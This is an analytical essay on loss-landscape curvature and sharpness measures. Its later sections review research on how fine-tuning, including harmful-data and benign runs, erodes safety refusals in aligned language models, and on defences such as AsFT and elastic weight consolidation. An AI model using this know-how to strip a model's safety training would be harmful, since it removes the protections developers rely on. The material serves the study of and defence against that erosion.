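Positive curvature is the best support for treating the loss around a trained model as a bowl, but it doesn't show that the model is at the bottom. In a bowl, a slope of g along a direction with curvature λ means that the loss is g²/(2λ) above its minimum. With a slope of 0.01, the loss can fall by only 0.0000005 if λ is 100, but by 0.5 if λ is 0.0001. A small gradient is therefore poor evidence that training has finished, because much of the remaining improvement may lie in directions with low curvature.

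Meterez and colleagues estimated this excess loss direction by direction. The excess fell very slowly from sharper to flatter directions in the part of the spectrum they could resolve, roughly as the direction's rank to the power −0.15. If that trend held across the whole spectrum, the sharpest 1% of directions would account for only about 2% of the excess. Their loss curves also fit a pattern in which the loss approaches a limit of about 2.50 and the remaining gap roughly halves each time training length doubles.

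So the loss could still fall when training stopped. If someone disturbs such a model and resumes pretraining, the weights may recover quickly along the sharp directions, but overall they will keep moving towards lower loss and need not return to where they were. The model's abilities may still recover, since many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

### Evidence of a return to earlier behaviour

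In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to showing such a return in language models. Alignment here means fine-tuning a model towards behaviour its developers want, such as refusing harmful requests. They argue that aligned models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further, a tendency they call elasticity.

One experiment compared how hard it is to move a model forwards and backwards along a fine-tuning run. It used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and a Llama-3 model with 8 billion, with three successive versions saved from each model's run. Each version's answers were then used to train the other versions of the same model. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three datasets. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, with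 a median of 0.016.

The direction of the result is consistent, but the forward and backward runs used different text. Answers from an earlier version might be easier to predict. If so, the lower loss would be weak evidence that the model tends to return.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off, and ended lower. The effect grew with model size in Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining text in TinyLlama.

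Ji and colleagues compare the model to springs in series, one for each dataset, with the dataset's size as the stiffness. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment, so its spring is much stiffer and a disturbance stretches the alignment spring more. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and attributes the pull towards pretrained behaviour to the volume of data.

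Ji and colleagues record training losses and scores for the models' answers, but they don't measure curvature. Their theory concerns how well a model compresses each dataset. One could restate it in terms of curvature, because a loss summed over a thousand times as much text has about a thousand times the curvature if each piece of text contributes equally. But their theorem describes a model trained on the pretraining, alignment and new data together, whereas the later fine-tuning in their experiments used only the new examples. The pretraining loss therefore supplied no gradient during that fine-tuning and could not have pulled the weights back.

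The quick reversal needs another explanation. Alignment may leave the pretrained abilities largely intact, so that a few examples can bring them out again. This alone wouldn't explain why more positive training led to lower final scores. Even if there is a pull, it is toward the pretrained behaviour, and a model that returned to that behaviour would lose the refusals its developers had added.

### Adding the missing spring

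Elastic weight consolidation is a training method that supplies a pull towards the old weights when the old data is absent. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it to let a network learn a new task without forgetting an earlier one. It minimises

new loss + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which is the squared slope of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over the old data. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), which discusses the method as one remedy for forgetting, describes the Fisher matrix as measuring how sensitive the model's likelihood is to changes in each weight.

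*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the penalty as a quadratic approximation of the old task's loss around its optimum, where the slope is zero and only the curvature term remains. The Fisher matrix then replaces the Hessian. The two agree when the model's probabilities match the data, but the Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues. The penalty can therefore only pull weights back toward their old values, even where the true loss curves downward.

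Suppose one weight has F = 100 and another has F = 0.01, both start at 0, and the new task's loss for each is ½(x − 1)². With c = 1, the first weight settles at about 0.01 and the second at about 0.99. The penalty keeps the important weight almost still and lets the other move almost all the way to the new task's minimum.

The usual version keeps only one number per weight and ignores interactions between weights. This may be a serious omission in language models. When Granziol and Juarev ignored only the interactions between layers of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, their estimate of the Hessian's effect on a random change to the weights was off by 94% on average.

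Kirkpatrick and colleagues liken the penalty to "a spring anchoring the parameters to the previous solution". They had to add it because fine-tuning on the new task alone does not pull the weights back towards their old values. Without the penalty, both weights in the example would move to 1. The weight with F = 100 would raise the old loss by 50, and the other would raise it by only 0.005. The weights with high curvature are therefore the ones that continued training on the old loss would hold most firmly, and also the ones whose movement would raise that loss most once that training stops.

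## The view that curvature reflects how a model is written and what it has learned

Sceptics have two objections to the flatness view and the positive-curvature view, which both treat curvature as evidence of how durable a model is. First, different sets of weights can define the same function but have very different curvature, so a measured curvature depends partly on which set training produced. Second, some functions need precise weights, so high curvature may only show that a model has learned something intricate.

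### One function with many curvatures

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output depends on the weights only through the product ab. If the right product is 1, we can write the loss as L = ½(ab − 1)².

Wherever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at a = 1, b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. The second model is about fifty times sharper, but both models give the same output for every input because ab is 1 in each. A change of the weights that keeps every output the same is called a reparameterisation.

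*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for deep networks built from rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α doesn't change what the network computes. But it divides the curvature within the first layer by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second by α².

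Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is as large as you like. In deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues could raise many eigenvalues at once, so a measure that ignores a few extreme eigenvalues has the same problem.

Measuring the size of the flat region doesn't help either. In the two-weight model, the loss stays below 0.005 when ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. These points form a strip along the curve b = 1/a, with height 0.2/a at each a. Between a = 1 and a = A, the strip has area 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove a similar result for rectified networks. Apart from trivial minima where a whole layer is zero, every minimum lies in a low-loss region of infinite volume, so these minima are all equally flat by this measure.

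One argument against the claim that flat minima generalise better is that two sets of weights that give the same outputs must generalise equally well, even if their curvatures differ. Curvature therefore cannot determine generalisation by itself. The same reasoning applies to tolerance to input changes, because rewording a prompt has the same effect on two versions of a model that always give the same outputs, however much their curvatures differ.

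### The same freedom in language models

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on information from other tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and the dot product of the two determines how much the first token draws on the second. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every dot product the same.

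Scaling is only one example. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) points out that you can apply any invertible matrix to the queries without changing the loss, if you apply a matching inverse to the keys. Suppose a head uses queries and keys of length 128, computed from token vectors of length 4,096. Its query and key matrices contain about a million weights, and the invertible matrix can vary in 128², or 16,384, independent ways. The loss is therefore exactly constant along about 1.6% of the directions in those weights. This symmetry explains some of a model's flat directions, but far from most of them.

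Many current models have less of this freedom because they rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) notes that this breaks the rotational symmetry except for rotations within those pairs. If we count scalings of each pair as well, the head in the example keeps 128 free directions instead of 16,384.

Transformers have other symmetries. A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed directly into it makes almost no difference to the output. Doubling those weights cuts their curvature to a quarter. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, which *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes for small networks, changes neither the output nor the eigenvalues. It can move the model far away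 in weight space, though, so a large distance between two models doesn't prove that they behave differently.

### The sharper version really is more fragile

Defenders of curvature can fairly reply that the two versions of the two-weight model respond differently when someone changes their weights. If b rises by 0.1, the product goes from 1 to 1.1 in the version at (1, 1), but from 1 to 2 in the version at (10, 0.1). Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight raises the loss by an average of 0.01 in the first version and 0.50 in the second, a fifty-fold difference that the curvature correctly predicts.

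The difference disappears if the noise is proportional to the weights. Noise of 10% of each weight's size raises the average loss by 0.01 in both versions. So raw curvature can describe how well a model tolerates a weight change, provided we specify the size of the change to each weight.

Rounding to the nearest 0.25 does not change the version at (1, 1), but it turns (10, 0.1) into (10, 0), whose output is always zero. Floating-point formats such as bfloat16 round each number roughly in proportion to its size, so they would affect the two versions about equally.

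The versions also behave differently under further training. Suppose both are fine-tuned towards a product of 2, using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. The first step raises the product from 1 to 1.002 in the flatter version and to 1.10 in the sharper one. Gradient descent returns to the original minimum only if the learning rate is below 1 in the flatter version and below 0.02 in the sharper one.

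Training may not produce weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1). In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start out balanced stay balanced. Weight decay pushes unbalanced weights towards equal size. For a given product, a² + b² is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, so rewriting this model can raise its curvature without limit but can't lower it below 2. Two models with the same architecture and training recipe may therefore have reasonably comparable curvatures, but this is much less safe to assume for models with different architectures or optimisers.

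### Measures that allow for the size of the weights

Researchers have tried to fix the sharpness measure by making it account for the size of the weights. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which looks for the largest rise in loss while letting large weights move further than small ones. For small moves, this amounts to multiplying the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| and taking the largest eigenvalue of the result. In the two-weight model, every entry becomes 1 in both versions, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 in both.

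*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) defines relative flatness, a measure that combines the curvature of a single layer with the size of its weights. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper model. The paper's theory starts from the fact that multiplying a layer's weights by a matrix has the same effect as multiplying its inputs by that matrix. A layer that tolerates proportional changes to its weights therefore also tolerates certain changes to the features it receives.

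To link this to generalisation, Petzka and colleagues assume that each input has one right answer, which stays the same for nearby features. That is often reasonable for classifying photographs, but it doesn't fit next-token prediction, because the same passage can continue in many ways.

A third measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, is the square root of wᵀFw, where w is the list of weights and F is the Fisher matrix used in elastic weight consolidation. It measures how strongly a model's predictions change when all the weights grow by the same percentage. In simple rectified networks without bias terms, the norm depends only on the outputs, so it stays the same under any reparameterisation. Transformers don't meet those conditions exactly. Petzka and colleagues also object that the norm lacks a strong theoretical link to generalisation.

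| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | about 100 | Reordering neurons |
| Adaptive sharpness (rescaled largest eigenvalue) | 2 | 2 | Rescaling individual weights, if the outputs stay the same |
| Relative flatness of b | 1 | 1 | Rescaling whole layers or neurons, if the outputs stay the same |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 2 | 2 | Any reparameterisation, in networks that meet its conditions |

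The three rescaled measures do not show that the two versions respond differently to noise of a fixed size. They are better for comparing functions, and worse for predicting the effect of a fixed-size change to the weights.

Adaptive sharpness accounts for scaling the queries and keys in attention, but not for mixing their entries with a matrix. It also still depends on the scale of the logits. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by a constant above 1 lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing which classes it picks. Dividing the logits by their spread before measuring sharpness removes this dependence on scale.

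### Rescaled sharpness was a poor guide to generalisation

If arbitrary scaling were the main problem with sharpness, adaptive sharpness should predict generalisation well. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, comparing only models with the same architecture and training data. They measured how well sharpness predicted test error with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

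They first tested 56 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models' test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. They then tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness didn't predict which versions did best on ordinary photographs, and the flatter versions did worse on sketches and other unusual images.

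The language test used 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. They scored almost the same on ordinary test examples but very differently on examples designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. In one category, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the larger pool from which the 50 came. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so sharpness did not track a large difference in behaviour between models with the same architecture and data.

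Da Silva and colleagues argue that adaptive sharpness may have failed because it ignores most of the symmetry in attention. They propose geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent sets of weights as a single point and measures the loss along curved paths between those points. On image and language transformers, they report that it correlates more strongly with generalisation than any earlier measure they know of. Geodesic sharpness reduces to adaptive sharpness to first order, and the improvement comes from the higher-order terms.

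But even with a complete correction for symmetry, researchers would still have to choose which measure of sharpness to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a model made of many pairs of weights, where each pair's product multiplies one input. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the products' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values.

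Suppose one model has products 1 and 0 and another has 0.6 and 0.6. The first is flatter on average because its products have a smaller sum (1 against 1.2), but the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest product is smaller (0.6 against 1). The sum predicts generalisation better when only a few inputs matter, and the largest product predicts it better when many do. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires knowing a good deal about the data.

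### Sharpness as a sign of what a model has learned

Sharpness may not reliably indicate poor generalisation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that it reflects the complexity of the function a model has learned.

Their clearest experiment used 100 points on two circles, one inside the other. A small network learned which circle each point was on. The researchers varied the inner circle's size from 0 to 0.9 times the outer circle's and trained 100 networks at each size. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly. As the gap between the circles narrowed, both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness increased.

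For example, a network might tell two concentric circles apart by comparing a point's distance from the centre with a threshold. If the circles have radii of 0.1 and 1, a threshold of 0.55 can shift by almost 0.45 in either direction before the network makes mistakes. If the radii are 0.9 and 1, a threshold of 0.95 can shift by less than 0.05. Both networks have learned their task perfectly, but the second task requires more precise weights. In this case, sharpness gives some indication of how much weight change a network can tolerate, but it isn't a sign of bad training.

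When Mason-Williams and colleagues randomised some of the labels instead, the networks had to memorise them. Training took up to 20,000 passes through the data, compared with 300 before, and the networks were even sharper, by orders of magnitude on the relative flatness measure. High sharpness can therefore accompany either memorisation or a correct solution to a task with little room for error.

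A second demonstration is less convincing. Networks trained to reproduce standard mathematical functions found sharper solutions for the more intricate ones. But over the inputs used, the intricate Rosenbrock function reaches about 25,000, while the simple Sphere function stays below 25. Some of the difference in sharpness may come from the size of the numbers the networks had to produce.

### Better models at sharper minima

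They then trained 240 copies each of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG19, on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The copies came from combining six training methods, two batch sizes, two learning rates and ten random seeds. For each seed, all six methods used the same starting weights and data order.

The plain method used no regularisation (techniques intended to help the model generalise). The other methods used weight decay, SAM, or augmentation (training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images), alone or in combination. The table gives averages for a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The corrupted images contain changes such as noise, compression and altered contrast.

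| Model and training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| ResNet-18, weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-18, SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
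| ResNet-18, augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |
| VGG19, plain | 78.2% | 0.160 | 64.3% | 0.022 | 7.4 |
| VGG19, augmentation and SAM | 90.3% | 0.019 | 71.3% | 4.28 | 1,609 |

The plain models were the flattest and did worst, or tied for worst, on every test. Training with augmentation and SAM together made ResNet-18 more than a hundred times sharper on both measures, but it was also more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. Its predictions also depended less on the random seed. Two models trained with augmentation and SAM disagreed on 6.9% of test images, compared with 28.2% for two plain models.

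Mason-Williams and colleagues also perturbed the weights directly. On the original images, the average change in loss was about 1,500 times larger for ResNet-18 trained with augmentation and SAM than for the plain version. So the loss of the model that coped best with altered images was much more sensitive to changes in its weights. This comparison doesn't correct for the size of the weights, and they don't report whether the perturbations changed any of the model's classifications.

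Sharper models are not necessarily better. Weight decay doubled the Fisher–Rao norm of ResNet-18 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. For VGG19 at a learning rate of 0.01, it raised the norm from 0.004 to 5.12 while accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM improved ResNet-18's accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered its Fisher–Rao norm.

Among plain models, flatter ones were also more accurate. A ResNet-18 trained with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01 reached 85.0% accuracy with a Fisher–Rao norm of 0.003, making it both flatter and more accurate than the plain model in the table. The relationship between sharpness and quality can therefore reverse depending on the models compared. For this reason, Mason-Williams and colleagues warn against comparing sharpness across architectures or training settings.

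The evidence here is stronger that training methods affect sharpness than that a more complex function causes it. Both measures in the table also fall towards zero as a model becomes certain of its training answers, so part of the increase may reflect lower confidence.

A test with randomised CIFAR-10 labels has a related weakness. The researchers computed the Fisher–Rao norm using the original labels, which the models trained on random labels had not learned, so the norm partly reflects errors on the original labels. It rose from 0.031 to 283 as the share of random labels went from zero to 100%, while relative flatness, which doesn't depend on the labels in this test, rose only from 33.7 to 47.1.

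The only language experiment used a four-layer version of GPT-2 that predicted which of 15 countries a name came from. With augmentation and SAM, its calibration error fell from 0.080 to 0.016 and its Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.044 to 1.81, much as in the image models. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.1%.

Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from vision, with the rest from synthetic tasks and this one small language dataset. They also leave open how their results would change under AdamW, which is commonly used to train language models. Their GPT-2 only sorted names into categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that writes text would follow the same pattern.

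## Does it matter in which direction the weights move?

The loss around a trained model can be flat in nearly every direction and rise sharply in a few. Tests with random noise would almost never reveal those few directions, but fine-tuning might move the weights along them.

### A million weights and one sharp direction

Suppose a model with a million weights is at a minimum of its loss, where one eigenvalue of the Hessian is 100 and the other 999,999 are 0.0001. If the weights move a distance of 1 along the sharp direction, the loss rises by half of 100, or 50, under the quadratic approximation.

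A random move of the same length spreads over all million directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues give the average rise in loss for such a move as the trace divided by twice the number of weights (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, 2026). They use the Fisher matrix for one ability, but the algebra is the same for the Hessian. The trace here is about 200, so the average rise is 200 divided by 2,000,000, or 0.0001, and the worst move raises the loss 500,000 times as much.

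Repeating the random test many times wouldn't help. A random move of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.001 along the sharp direction. That component would have to be 0.14, about 140 times its typical size, to raise the loss by 1, and no feasible number of trials would produce one that large.

An update can do damage without pointing straight along the sharp direction, as the table shows for moves of length 1.

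| Component along the sharp direction | Angle to the sharp direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (typical random move) | 89.9° | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0° | 50 |

A move at 84.3° to the sharp direction is nearly perpendicular to it, but raises the loss 5,000 times as much as a typical random move. Even a slight tendency towards the sharp direction is therefore enough to make fine-tuning behave very differently from noise.

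### The worst direction in real models

Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in the three chat models they had tested with random noise. They repeatedly adjusted a direction to make the loss as high as possible while keeping it the same length as a noise vector. In all three models, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step along the direction they found.

Moving a real model's weights in some directions therefore does far more harm than moving them in a random direction. Springer and colleagues cite related evidence from pruning research, where altering a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals but altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

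The worst-case search doesn't show how small a change can do damage, because the scores had already reached their lowest level at the first step. That step may have been large. In the random-noise test on Qwen2.5-7B, each step was 0.0005 per weight, or a total distance of about 44. If the worst-case test used the same spacing, its first step was about 14 times the distance that Chen and colleagues measured for a complete fine-tuning run on ordinary instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as training a chatbot to summarise emails, also doesn't search for damaging directions, so the directions of actual fine-tuning runs are more informative.

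### Three fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues subtracted the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of three further-trained versions to get three directions. They rescaled these directions to the length of the noise vectors to compare the effects of equally long moves.

One direction came from the official long-context version of the model, which its developers trained to handle much longer inputs. Moving the weights in this direction had about the same effect as adding random noise, and the model stayed safe within the basin found in the noise tests.

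Another direction came from training the model for one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. Along this direction, the model kept its abilities over a narrower range and lost them more abruptly outside it.

For the last direction, they fine-tuned the model briefly on harmful data. Its refusals disappeared quickly, but its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding did not fall much. So the same direction can be flat for one ability and sharp for another.

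A similar split appeared with programming examples that contained hidden security flaws. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning on such examples can make a model give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The region of safe behaviour was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code than along the gradient from secure versions of the same examples. The region for MMLU, a test of general exam questions, was about equally wide along both gradients.

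Rescaling makes the directions comparable, but it can take the weights far beyond where training left them. The long-context update moved Qwen2.5-7B a distance of 152, while two Alpaca runs moved it 0.25 and 3.14, depending on the learning rate. Noise of σ = 0.003 has a length of about 260, so even the longer Alpaca update must be multiplied by more than 80 to match it. The narrow region along the Alpaca direction is therefore evidence about the shape of the landscape, but it doesn't show how much damage Alpaca training did.

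### Is random noise an upper bound on harm?

Chen and colleagues argue that the harm from adding random noise to the weights is an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning. They reason that benign fine-tuning aims to improve the model, so it should damage existing abilities less than a random change does. If they are right, a developer could test a model with noise once and know the most harm that later benign fine-tuning could do.

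The trouble with this argument is that fine-tuning is designed to lower the loss on the new data and doesn't check the loss on the old data. There is also reason to expect fine-tuning to move the weights along sharp directions more often than noise does. Small moves along a sharp direction usually change the model's predictions a lot, and gradient descent makes larger changes to the weights that most influence the predictions for the new data. If the old and new tasks rely on some of the same weights, the update will probably move them more along directions that are sharp for the old task.

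The Alpaca result also counts against the bound. Alpaca is not a harmful dataset, but moving the weights in its direction did more damage than random noise of the same length. Chen and colleagues could reply that they reserve "benign" for fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data, which excludes Alpaca. That would save the bound, but it would also exclude many uses of fine-tuning, since people often fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

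Their figures for a smaller model are harder to reconcile with the bound. They pretrained models with 127 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then either added noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models on other data, and measured the loss on OpenWebText again. The table compares a model trained with the AdamW optimiser and one trained with continuous dropout, which multiplies the model's internal signals by random factors during training.

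| Change to the weights | Distance moved | Loss, AdamW model | Loss, dropout model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.005 | 56 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.025 | 282 | 4.62 | 3.45 |
| Fine-tuning on C4 (web text) | 0.56 | 3.51 | 4.24 |
| Fine-tuning on code | 0.56 | 3.59 | 4.32 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 0.56 | 3.39 | 3.25 |

Fine-tuning on C4 moved the AdamW model a hundredth as far as the weaker noise did, but raised the loss by 0.46, compared with 0.02 for the noise. If the quadratic approximation held over both distances and the slope were negligible, the curvature along the fine-tuning direction would be roughly 200,000 times the average. C4 is also web text, so unusual subject matter can't easily explain the difference.

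Chen and colleagues report a "strict correspondence" between tolerating noise and resisting forgetting, but the dropout model is a counterexample. It withstood strong noise much better than the AdamW model but forgot more when fine-tuned on web text or code. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it did slightly better than the AdamW model at the distance shown, but much worse at three times that distance. Noise tolerance doesn't limit how much harm fine-tuning can do, but it is still informative, since a model that Chen and colleagues trained with random noise in its weights withstood both noise and fine-tuning better than the AdamW model.

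### Keeping fine-tuning near the alignment direction

If some directions are much more dangerous than others, a developer could try to keep fine-tuning away from them. *AsFT* proposes doing this using the alignment direction, which is the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of a counterpart without safety training, usually the base model. This difference includes the changes that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, along with everything else the developer changed at that stage.

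The researchers compared moving the weights along this direction with moving them along directions obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. They measured, on a relative scale, how far each model's weights could move before the model became unsafe.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

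They call this region a "narrow safety basin" because it is long in one direction and thin in another. In Llama-2-7B, they also found that the harmful directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and a cosine of zero means exactly perpendicular. They infer that alignment training built safety along one direction, and that moving the weights perpendicular to it compromises safety fastest because harmful updates lie in those perpendicular directions.

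AsFT splits each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part orthogonal to it. It then adds to the fine-tuning loss a penalty proportional to the squared length of the orthogonal part.

In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a task of sorting news articles by topic. The model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with the penalty. Its accuracy on the news task was 84.3% either way. When they replaced the news task with arithmetic, the penalty cut unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. Across four models on the news task, the penalty cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 43.1% to 7.6% and lowered average accuracy by half a percentage point. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead left the rate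 of unsafe answers high.

The penalty clearly reduced harm in these tests, but the results don't show that orthogonal moves are especially dangerous. In a model with billions of weights, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, including the random directions in which Peng and colleagues found a wide safety basin. The distances in the table compare the alignment direction with training on harmful data, which we would expect to remove refusals whatever its angle to the alignment direction. Moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction is also unsafe, because it turns the model back into its unaligned counterpart.

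A simpler explanation is that the penalty works by limiting how far the weights move overall. If we treat the alignment direction as a single vector, as the cosine measurement does, an update with a cosine of 0.0006 is almost entirely orthogonal to it, so penalising the orthogonal part is almost the same as penalising the total distance moved. Penalising the part along the alignment direction would hardly restrict a harmful update, which would explain why the reverse version failed.

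However, distance may not be the whole explanation. Lisa, another method that limits how far the weights drift, left 14.5% of answers unsafe on average across five proportions of harmful data, compared with 4.1% for AsFT. But the two methods also differ in other ways. A better control would be a plain penalty on distance, adjusted to keep the weights as close to their starting point as AsFT does.

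A variant of AsFT gives better evidence that direction matters. It is designed for cases where the unaligned weights are unavailable, so it uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning towards directions perpendicular to them. This cut unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, averaged over five dataset sizes. The standard method cut them to 3.2%, but it restricts movement in far more directions.

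### Directions that matter for safety also matter for learning

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the changes made by alignment training lie in a part of weight space specific to safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's, split the result into separate directions, and ranked these by how much of the difference each accounted for.

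They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the top-ranked directions. Harmful updates restricted to these directions made the model more harmful than the same updates restricted to random directions, although a similar share of the update survived either way. This is evidence against the idea that the top-ranked directions protect safety, because harmful updates restricted to them should then have done little damage. Mathematics updates were also more effective in the top-ranked directions than in random ones.

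In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on a mix of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics, then removed the top-ranked directions from the resulting weight update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but accuracy fell faster. They conclude that changing the weights in these directions has large effects, whether good or bad.

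Their experiments undermine the assumption that movement along alignment directions is safe. They also suggest that a developer who blocks the most sensitive directions will often block useful learning too. However, the experiments do not test AsFT's penalty, and they use many alignment directions, while the cosine measurement in *AsFT* uses one.

### Why a safe start may not stay safe

Fine-tuning can also start in a harmless direction and then turn. Suppose that changing weight x has no effect on the old loss, while the old loss has a curvature of 100 along weight y. Both weights start at zero, and near the start the fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.1xy. The first gradient lies entirely along x, so a check at the start would find nothing wrong. As x grows, the gradient gains a component along y, and training starts to change y as well.

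As x grows, however, the fine-tuning loss acquires a slope of 0.1x along y, and y begins to move. With very small steps, x is about t after training for a time t, and y is about −0.05t². The old loss therefore rises by about 0.125t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the increase by 16, from 0.125 at t = 1 to 2 at t = 2.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in fine-tuning if three conditions hold. The old ability must depend on a few sharp directions, the first fine-tuning gradient must have almost no component along them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path of the weights towards them. They conclude that methods that remove the dangerous directions from the update only once, at the start, will eventually fail.

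Their measurements support the first condition, since the Fisher matrix for safe answers had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. They didn't measure how much the path bends, which they say would take too much computation. Their proof therefore shows one way harmless fine-tuning can become harmful, but it is unclear how often this happens in real models.

### Measuring curvature along an update

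Relative critical sharpness is one practical way to measure curvature in the direction that fine-tuning will move the weights. Kalra and colleagues measured it on OLMo-2 7B at the end of pretraining. They computed updates from mixtures of pretraining text and mathematics, without training the model on them, and measured how far the weights could move along each update before the loss on pretraining text rose. A higher value means that the model starts forgetting after a smaller step.

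When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the value for pretraining text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks tested. Adding pretraining text lowered it, but the values for mathematics and exam questions rose when the mixture was almost all pretraining text. The curves crossed at about 70% pretraining text, where no single task limited the learning rate much more than the others. This estimate, made before training, was close to the 60% that gave the best compromise in the training runs.

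Relative critical sharpness depends on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature, though. Suppose that along the update, the pretraining loss initially falls with slope s and has curvature c. At a learning rate of η, the loss changes by about −ηs + ½η²c, so it returns to its starting value at η = 2s/c. Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that learning rate, which is c/s.

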